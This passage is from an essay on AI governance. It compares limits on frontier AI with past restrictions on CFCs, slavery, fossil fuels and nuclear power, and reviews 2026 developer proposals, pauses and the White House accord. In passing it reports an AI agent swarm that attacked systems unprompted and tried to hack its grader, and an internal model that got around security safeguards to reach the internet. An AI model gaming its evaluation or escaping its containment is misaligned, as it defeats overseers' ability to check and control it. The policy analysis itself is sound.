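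The plan would limit training runs to 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret centre with 1,600 could do it in about a week, so inspectors would have to find groups of that size.

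The plan also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Verifying this restriction looks much more like verifying a ban on biological weapons, because a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect this work. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before a senior scientist defected.

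An agreement between two countries might also fail to hold back a third. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

Governments will want to know how they can leave an agreement. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that length because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The remaining members would therefore have time to respond if an outsider started building one. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice. Members of the Montreal Protocol can leave with a year's notice once its limits have bound them for four years.

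Countries are more willing to join an agreement they can easily leave, because they have less fear of being the only one to stop. But an easy exit also makes the agreement less reassuring, because each side knows the other can leave. A fixed end date has a similar drawback, since companies that expect the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. Requiring notice of withdrawal helps only against a country that leaves openly, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while remaining a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

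Finke mentions a stronger arrangement that other researchers have proposed, in which the members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. If it worked, no country could continue development while the others had stopped. But each government would give its rivals the power to interrupt systems that its companies and public services might rely on.

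## Whether cases about minor products apply to technologies an economy depends on

The more an economy relies on AI, the less willing its government will be to let anyone interrupt it. That reliance is also behind a common objection to comparing AI with refrigerants and biological weapons:

- Beneficiaries have accepted restrictions mainly on products that mattered little to them or to the wider economy.
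- They accepted because they had so little to lose.
- Frontier AI matters a great deal to its developers, and increasingly to the economy and the armed forces.
- The earlier cases therefore give little reason to expect developers or governments to accept limits on AI.

*What does it take to ban a thing?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, looks at how governments banned CFCs, chemical weapons and child labour. One reader replied that governments are least likely to ban a technology that is already established, very profitable and militarily irreplaceable.

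Several of the earlier cases fit this view. DuPont and 3M gave up minor products, while Ethyl and Johns-Manville held on to their main ones for as long as they could. But a small stake does not guarantee acceptance, since DuPont opposed controls on CFCs for about a decade before accepting them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make a more detailed case. They argue that AI able to replace most human labour could make economies grow about ten times as fast as they do now. Governments have hardly ever had to regulate a technology with such large potential benefits, so they compare it with the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s England banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and the government had given up by the 1840s.

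The English example is better evidence about enforcement than about consent, because England was denying its machines to other countries while using them freely at home. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is also narrower than the objection. They think regulation is unlikely to hold back AI's economic effects for several decades, but accept that it could delay them.

### Four measures of dependence

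Four measures help show how central a technology is to an economy: its share of the owner's revenue, the number of people who depend on it, how easily they could replace it, and its military value. In the inequality, a large share of revenue raises B, the profit if nothing changes, and a good replacement raises S. Many dependent users or high military value lower p, because they make a government reluctant to act.

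The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Technology | Share of owners' revenue | Dependent users | Replacement | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1980s | Small | Most households in rich countries | Possible within about ten years | Low |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Not applicable | Almost none | Nuclear weapons | Low |
| Slavery in British colonies, 1833 | Nearly all, for planters | Merchants, lenders and buyers of sugar | Paid labour, at higher cost | Low |
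| Fossil fuels | Nearly all, for oil and coal companies | Almost everyone | Slow, and easiest for electricity | Very high |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, for most utilities | Millions, but only for electricity | Coal, gas and renewables | Some |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | From nearly all to a small part | Hundreds of millions | Older models, for many tasks | High and probably rising |

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, but most refrigerators and car air conditioners relied on them. Governments could still phase them out because other chemicals could provide the same cooling.

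Military value seems to be the hardest of the four to overcome. According to a Politico article quoted in the LessWrong essay, 162 countries had signed the treaty against landmines, but the United States, China, Russia and India had not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which they consider imperfect because it did not stop more states from acquiring the bomb. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reads the same history more favourably. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa dismantled its own. But most of this restraint came from states that never had the weapons,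 while the United States and the Soviet Union, which valued them most, kept thousands.

### The abolition of British slavery

Slavery is a difficult case for the objection, because planters in Britain's sugar colonies depended on it for almost all their income. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, but IALS (2021), a legal history blog, points out that the ban did nothing for people already enslaved. Campaigners founded the Anti-Slavery Society in 1823, and an Act of August 1833 ended slavery in most of the empire.

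The owners fought abolition for decades and then bargained over its terms. The government first offered them a £15 million loan, but they obtained a £20 million gift and up to six years of forced labour, called apprenticeship, from the people the Act was supposed to free. The roughly 800,000 enslaved people received no compensation. According to Quartz, John Gladstone, a slave owner and former chairman of the West India Association, pressed for the owners' compensation and helped calculate it. Researchers at University College London have traced awards to 46,000 owners, according to their summary in the REF, Britain's review of university research.

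The Treasury said in a tweet, which the historian David Olusoga criticised, that the payment was 40 per cent of the national budget and that the government finished repaying the loan in 2015. National income is a fairer measure of the burden, because governments then spent a much smaller share of it than they do now. The payment was roughly 5 per cent of a year's income, and the same share of American output today would be about $1.6 trillion. Even so, the owners got less than half of the roughly £45 million that official valuers thought the enslaved people were worth.

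Historians disagree about how much Britain gave up by banning the slave trade. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence and that British industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies' share of British trade was at least as large around 1807 as in earlier decades. In his view, the ban came before the decline and helped cause it. Abolition is another example of an owner giving up a fading product if Williams is right, but if Drescher is, Britain damaged a valuable business largely because its public had come to find it intolerable.

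Many economic historians side with Drescher about 1807. The colonies were weaker by 1833, and UCL's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* (2013) lists financiers' and merchants' doubts about slavery's long-term benefits as one cause of abolition. It gives equal weight to the popular campaign and to the resistance of enslaved people, including a major rebellion in Jamaica at Christmas 1831.

Slavery was central to the planters' business but less important to Britain, whose largest industry, cotton textiles, went on using cotton that enslaved Americans had picked. In the American South, where enslaved people had a higher market value than all the country's railways and factories combined, owners went to war to keep slavery. In 1862 President Abraham Lincoln offered to pay the slave states that had stayed in the Union to free people gradually, and they refused. The British case suggests that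 owners can accept losing nearly everything they have if the state is willing to pay them and can manage without their business. Payment seems not to be enough when a whole region's economy depends on the practice, as the American South's did.

### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and their emissions reached another record in 2025. The annual UN climate conference first called for a move away from fossil fuels as a whole in 2023, at its 28th meeting.

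Governments have had more success replacing single uses of fossil fuels. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in September 2024. A carbon tax had made coal more expensive than gas, and wind power had grown quickly. Households noticed little, because they did not mind where their electricity came from. Most still heat their homes with gas and drive cars that burn oil, and these uses are harder to replace.

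Companies have also accepted restrictions unevenly. Germany paid its lignite producers to close, while BP promised to cut its oil and gas output and then abandoned the target. The fossil fuel case therefore supports the objection for quick or complete restrictions, but it also suggests that governments can remove part of a technology the economy depends on if they begin where people have an alternative.

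### Nuclear power

Several rich countries have restricted or given up nuclear power despite its value. Austria finished a reactor in the 1970s and then voted never to start it. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in April 2023. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, estimates the loss from such decisions at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. A companion essay, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the annual cost to some countries higher, at tens of billions of dollars. Many of the deaths would come from air pollution, since coal often supplied the power instead.

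The essay attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American plants to safety rules. It also describes how restriction can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, construction costs fell by a steady percentage each time nuclear capacity doubled. Opposition and regulation then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build. Other researchers give more weight to high interest rates and to slower growth in demand for electricity.

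AI Impacts also points to the incentives of regulators, who take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. This may explain how an agency can hold back a valuable technology for decades without anyone deciding to give it up.

Reactor owners did not generally consent to closures. German utilities sued over the closures but failed to stop them, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in partial compensation. France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, never seriously tried to close them all. Japan cut its use of reactors more than the objection would predict. They had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in 2011, but from September 2013 to August 2015 it ran none. It imported expensive gas instead, and later began to restart the reactors. For a few years,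 a frightened public can apparently stop a country from using a technology it depends on, provided that there is a substitute.

### Missing cases and hindsight

AI Impacts has investigated two other technologies that people held back from. One is geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The other is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding such trials during the covid pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths.

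These sums are as large as many forecasts for AI, but they are mostly benefits to the public. A vaccine maker could not have charged the world for the lives saved by finishing two months early, and nobody can charge for cooler weather. AI Impacts gives this as its biggest reason to doubt its own cases, since the real temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. It expects developers to capture AI's value more easily than anyone could capture that of geoengineering or nuclear power. In the terms used here, the cases involve large losses to society but provide little evidence about beneficiaries with a large B.

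Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog collects a much broader range of cases. It includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled, and mechanised sawmills, which English inventors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks such lists are probably too short, because a weapon that a committee rejected may leave only a forgotten memorandum as evidence.

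Hindsight is another problem for the objection. A technology becomes central only after years of wide use, so one abandoned early will always look minor. Suppose ten inventions could each have transformed the economy, and governments stopped three of them at an early stage. A historian who saw that the other seven had become central while those three remained obscure might conclude that governments never restrict anything important. That conclusion would be wrong, because the restriction kept the three projects obscure.

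Collections of cases of restraint have the opposite bias, because the people who compile them look for restraint and do not count the occasions when nobody held back. Neither kind of collection can therefore show how often restraint happens.

Hindsight matters less for today's AI than for models that developers have yet to build, because hundreds of millions of people already use today's AI. Maas also lists features that helped past restraint but are weak or absent in AI: long and uncertain development with nothing to sell on the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI developers sell each model while they work on the next.

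### How large AI has become

*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that American business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent between July and September 2026. Investment in information-processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, rose by 37.4 per cent.

Estimates of how much AI adds to growth vary widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share at about one-third. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about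 equally important in the third quarter. Because GDP counts only what a country produces, a company that spends $100 million on imported servers raises investment and imports by the same amount and leaves GDP unchanged. Chinn's figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, so AI's true contribution is probably above zero but well below the highest estimates.

A halt would also free workers and equipment, so some other construction would presumably resume. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is drawing these resources away from other projects, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. But a strict limit on AI could also reverse the gains in share prices to which Baker attributes much of the growth in consumer spending. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies,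 most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That figure overstates AI's share, because much of these companies' value comes from phones, advertising and shopping.

All these figures come from a building boom, and an economy can spend heavily on a technology before depending on it. The number of users is a better sign of dependence. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Many of them could probably manage without it, as they did a few years earlier, though that will get harder as companies reorganise their work around AI.

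### A company that sells only AI

Anthropic, which gets practically all of its revenue from AI, filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares in October 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. Press reports said the company was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

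Alphabet, which owns Google, also develops frontier models, but about three-quarters of its $350 billion in revenue in 2024 came from advertising. If frontier AI stopped improving, Alphabet would still have a very large business. On this measure, Alphabet's position is closer to DuPont's, while Anthropic's is closer to Johns-Manville's.

Alphabet has more at stake than the comparison suggests. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $389.9 billion of computing power from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Those companies could lose a major customer if a limit stopped Anthropic's growth. Google also uses AI in its search engine, and a competitor with a better model might take its advertising income.

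The share of revenue a company earns from AI does not predict its public position either. Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising, opposes the pre-release reviews that Anthropic has asked for.

### Limiting only the frontier

The strongest reply to the objection is that nobody is asking developers to give up AI as a whole. Amodei wants to slow the development of more capable models, and even the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing ones. The relevant loss is the next improvement, or the time spent waiting for it.

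States have accepted limits of this kind on technologies they considered vital. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This ended most of the radioactive fallout from their tests, and they went on to test hundreds of weapons underground. They could agree because they could give up the most harmful part of testing and keep the part they valued.

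The loss from slower progress depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. Suppose, using invented rates, that the value of AI would grow by 40 per cent a year without a limit and by 20 per cent with one. With the limit, AI would be worth 14 per cent less than without it after one year, 37 per cent less after three years and 54 per cent less after five. Even then it would be worth about two and a half times as much as at the start, so users would keep what they already had and lose only some of the improvement.

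A limit also becomes harder to maintain as developers find better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ in five years. To keep such a model out of reach, a government would have to keep lowering its threshold and eventually monitor much smaller computing centres. This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years.

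### What the frontier is worth to developers

With AI, the most dangerous part may also be the most profitable. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Self-improvement is also one of the developments that most worry safety researchers.

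A common limit would cost less than the 80 per cent figure implies, however. Customers move to new models partly because those models are available. Many would leave for a competitor if Anthropic alone stopped releasing new models, but most would have no reason to leave if every developer stopped, because the existing models would still be the best on sale. For example, two companies that split a market worth 100 equally might each spend 15 on a new model just to keep up with the other. If both stopped, each would still sell 50 and would save 15. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, as one would expect from this reasoning.

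New models also enlarge the market, since Anthropic's revenue could not have risen more than thirteenfold in a year if it had only taken sales from others. Under a freeze, growth would have to come from selling existing models to new customers. But Anthropic has already promised to buy $475 billion or more of cloud computing, according to Kahn, which is about seven years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little computing, and the prospectus states that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

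Investors have also paid for growth in advance. A valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion is 22 to 30 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If a freeze led investors to value the company at five times revenue, which is a guess, it would be worth about $340 billion, and its owners would have lost about four-fifths of the value of their shares. A limit on the frontier alone can therefore cost a specialised developer nearly as much as losing its whole business, even if its customers notice little.

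A catastrophe would destroy that value too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CFCs never threatened DuPont's existence in this way. Unlike the owners of an ordinary technology that an economy depends on, AI owners who believe the warning have this reason to accept a limit, though those who doubt it will see only what the limit would make them lose.

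The separation that made the 1963 treaty possible is also harder to make with AI. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that people might be content for a generation with the benefits of narrow systems, which do particular tasks and carry less risk. Another replied that no clear line divides narrow systems from riskier general ones, and that because general systems are more profitable, developers would be tempted to convince themselves that their products counted as narrow.

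The public does not yet depend on AI models that have not been built. A government can therefore limit the next generation of models without taking anything away from voters, whereas rationing petrol would take away something they already use. This advantage is temporary, because once a model has been on sale for a few years, companies will have built their work around it, and withdrawing it will be much more disruptive than delaying its release would have been.

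## Frontier AI developers who ask for limits

The limits that leading AI developers proposed in 2026 would mostly apply to the next generation of models. Amodei's proposals became stricter between July and the end of November, but he never proposed giving up development altogether.

### The July plans and the essay of 12 September

Over five weeks ending in mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin notes that until then AI companies had usually tested their own models and reported the results. All three wanted outside tests and a US-led body that could restrict access to a model it judged too dangerous. The plans mainly covered releases, so a company could still have trained a dangerous model and used it in its own research.

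By September Amodei had concluded that development itself had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

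Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that companies could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe, which the evaluators would confirm. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

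Its main competitors responded the same day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed about 90 minutes later. That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

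### The White House accord

The government was less enthusiastic about limits. Parekh (2026) recalls in the newsletter essay *AI* that it called the alarm a hoax. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia instead signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's terms. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and independent directors should oversee everyone involved. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards.

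The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on how capable models may become or how quickly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. He also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

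Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work may see much less than an evaluator with an office, a pass and a company laptop.

In 1986 the EPA wanted faster cuts in CFCs than DuPont did. In 2026 three leading AI developers wanted regulation, while the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This reversal is easier to understand if the US government is itself a beneficiary of AI, since it expects the technology to bring growth and an advantage over China. So far it has not accepted a restriction on either.

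### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei returned to the subject with a draft of what a law might contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A developer would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
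- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A developer would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the plan's clearest limit on the speed of development. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to build and depends on help from the previous one. A company would produce about three generations a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

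Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing AI development. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large and that companies can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours later. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and commits OpenAI to keep building smarter AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

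OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would score 4, and a better model that gave it one in two would score 2. Under a common limit based on this score, every company would have to use the same test text and keep it out of training, because a model trained on it would score too well. Perplexity is also a poor direct measure of whether a model is dangerous.

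Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as their post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is somewhat harsh, since Altman and Brockman wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But like DuPont's pledge of 1975, the proposal requires nothing until somebody decides the condition has been met, and the companies will have a lot of influence over that decision.

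### What the companies have given up

A company can endorse a proposal without giving anything up, so the steps companies have already taken are better evidence that they accept limits. By early December, Anthropic had taken most of those steps.

| Step | Company | What limits the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with OpenAI promising to follow | The company can withdraw their access |
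| Pause in training and testing the most capable models | OpenAI | It lasted less than two weeks |
| Postponed share offering | OpenAI | Private investors can still provide money |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic | Existing models remain on sale |
| Initial training of the next models delayed by at least six weeks | Anthropic | Other research can continue |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Safety and security staff can use it at once |
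| Over 100 more technical staff moving to safety and security | Anthropic | The company can move them back |

OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the pause began after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, because a company that has just lost control of a model has to find out what went wrong.

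Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would erase nearly half that lead.

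The delay looks smaller next to the speed of Anthropic's recent progress. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did at its earlier pace.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but the rise does not prove that the delay cost nothing. Anthropic disclosed on the same day that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some encryption, and investors may also have read the delay as a sign of how powerful those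 models were.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to interpret. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A private company also doesn't have to explain expensive delays to public shareholders every quarter. Anthropic did go public, raising $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record.

Both companies kept releasing models after the September essay. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before Amodei disclosed the company's pause in general releases. The day before his second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models. VandeHei and Allen noted on 2 December that there were still no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after the first essay.

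### Selling existing models during a slowdown

DuPont backed limits on CFCs before it had substitutes for most of their uses, whereas AI developers could keep selling their current models during a slowdown. Anthropic's pause in general releases, for example, leaves its current models on the market.

But current models are a good substitute only while competitors are held back too. S, the profit under a restriction, is therefore much higher when all companies must wait than when one slows down alone.

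Narrower models are less promising for the companies that have asked for limits. Amodei's plan would not restrict the many small models that businesses are building for particular tasks. That protects those businesses, but a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars on general-purpose models cannot easily earn as much from small ones, which many other firms can also build.

Developers can also use a new model for their own research even if regulators block its release, whereas DuPont had no such use for an unsold refrigerant. A rule that covered only releases would therefore let developers keep much of a frontier model's value, and it would not address the danger that worries Amodei most. So the second essay's rules on internal use and training would burden developers more than the July plans would.

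### Nvidia, Meta and the developers of open models

Not everyone in the industry supports pacing. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed with Amodei in September, while the heads of other companies agreed with him. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slower pace could reduce its sales without giving it a safer product to sell instead. In this respect Nvidia resembles Ethyl, which supplied the lead additive that General Motors no longer wanted in petrol.

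Meta opposes reviews before release. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials might learn more from this than from a test of the finished model, but they would not be able to stop anything. Meta's policy statement does not mention outside audits, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord, which calls for them. He and Huang, who also signed, could accept the accord more easily than a slowdown because it left each company free to build what it liked.

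Developers of open models have their own reasons to resist, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. The companies do not form two clear camps on this. Google joined a statement in July in favour of open models, though its own Hassabis endorsed pacing. Microsoft proposed licences in 2023 for powerful models and for the data centres that train them, even though it sells computing power to other developers and might be expected to side with Nvidia. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in the week of the November essays that there was "no path forward without regulation".

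The division among CFC producers weakened the industry's claim that nobody could do without the chemicals. The split among AI companies has a similar effect, because Meta and Nvidia can hardly tell Congress that developers think a waiting period is impossible when Anthropic has begun a short one. But a government that does not want to regulate can cite the dissenters, such as Meta, which has warned about the consequences of even a short delay.

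### Whether other developers followed Anthropic

Three competitors joined Amodei within nine hours of his first essay, which suggests that they were not just following a defecting leader. Altman and Hassabis had published their own plans in July, and everyone had seen the same incidents over the summer. They may have been waiting for someone else to speak first, as in the five-firm example, or they may have reached the same view independently. Musk's endorsement is better evidence that the essay had influence, because he had stayed out of the earlier calls.

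Far more developers have endorsed limits than have taken costly steps to limit themselves. OpenAI promised to copy the embedded evaluators, but it paused training because of its own incident. VandeHei and Allen's account of the November announcements mentions no company that had matched Anthropic's delay. Anthropic is also less dominant than DuPont was, and a rival that puts off similar steps can gain customers from Anthropic's restraint.

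Amodei thinks companies can make their competitors safer by competing for staff, which he calls part of a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for evaluators or published safety research, which skilled staff value and companies can adopt cheaply. It is less likely to persuade a competitor to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

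Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting idea but worries that candidates will praise Anthropic's practices just to get a job there. He also points out that a leading developer can influence others more easily but makes the whole field move faster by staying in front, a drawback of the strategy that Amodei partly admits.

### Threats of a ban and the new Congress

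The September essay appeared about seven weeks before the congressional elections. Legislators were urging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep members in Washington to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

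The earlier inequality shows why even an unlikely ban could have this effect. Suppose a company earns 100 now, would earn 90 under a common waiting period and would earn 20 under a ban. Supporting the waiting period costs it 10, and refusing costs it 80 if a ban follows. It would expect to earn more by supporting the waiting period if it thought the chance of a ban was above one in eight. This assumes that its support would remove the threat of a ban, which no company can guarantee.

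The threat probably grew after the elections. Parekh describes the large Democratic gains as a blue wave, and Lotz reports that demands for new restrictions are building as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Regulators are also acting under existing laws. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. Such inquiries can be expensive, but they mainly concern companies' past conduct and are a weaker threat than Sanders's ban.

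Fear of harsher rules does not fully explain the companies' positions. All three had published plans by July, before the alarm of September, although some of them may have seen the pressure coming. Amodei's second essay also fits this explanation poorly. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a single national law that overrode state laws, much as American manufacturers came to accept federal efficiency standards partly to escape different rules in each state. Amodei argued that a federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI's position is closer to that of the manufacturers, since it treats state laws as a bridge to an eventual national standard.

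### Pressure from staff and from the incidents

Employees asked for limits before most of their employers made any sacrifice. In July, 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI and other companies joined an earlier call for limits. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity, days before Amodei published his first essay. Coxon later spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters, who numbered more than 100 according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

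Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Employees at these companies have more influence than DuPont's had because few people have the necessary skills and competitors would gladly hire them. If enough of them threatened to leave, B, the profit from carrying on as before, would fall. But they do not all want the same thing. Lotz describes some Anthropic employees who believe that humanity can safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, a view that Amodei has rejected.

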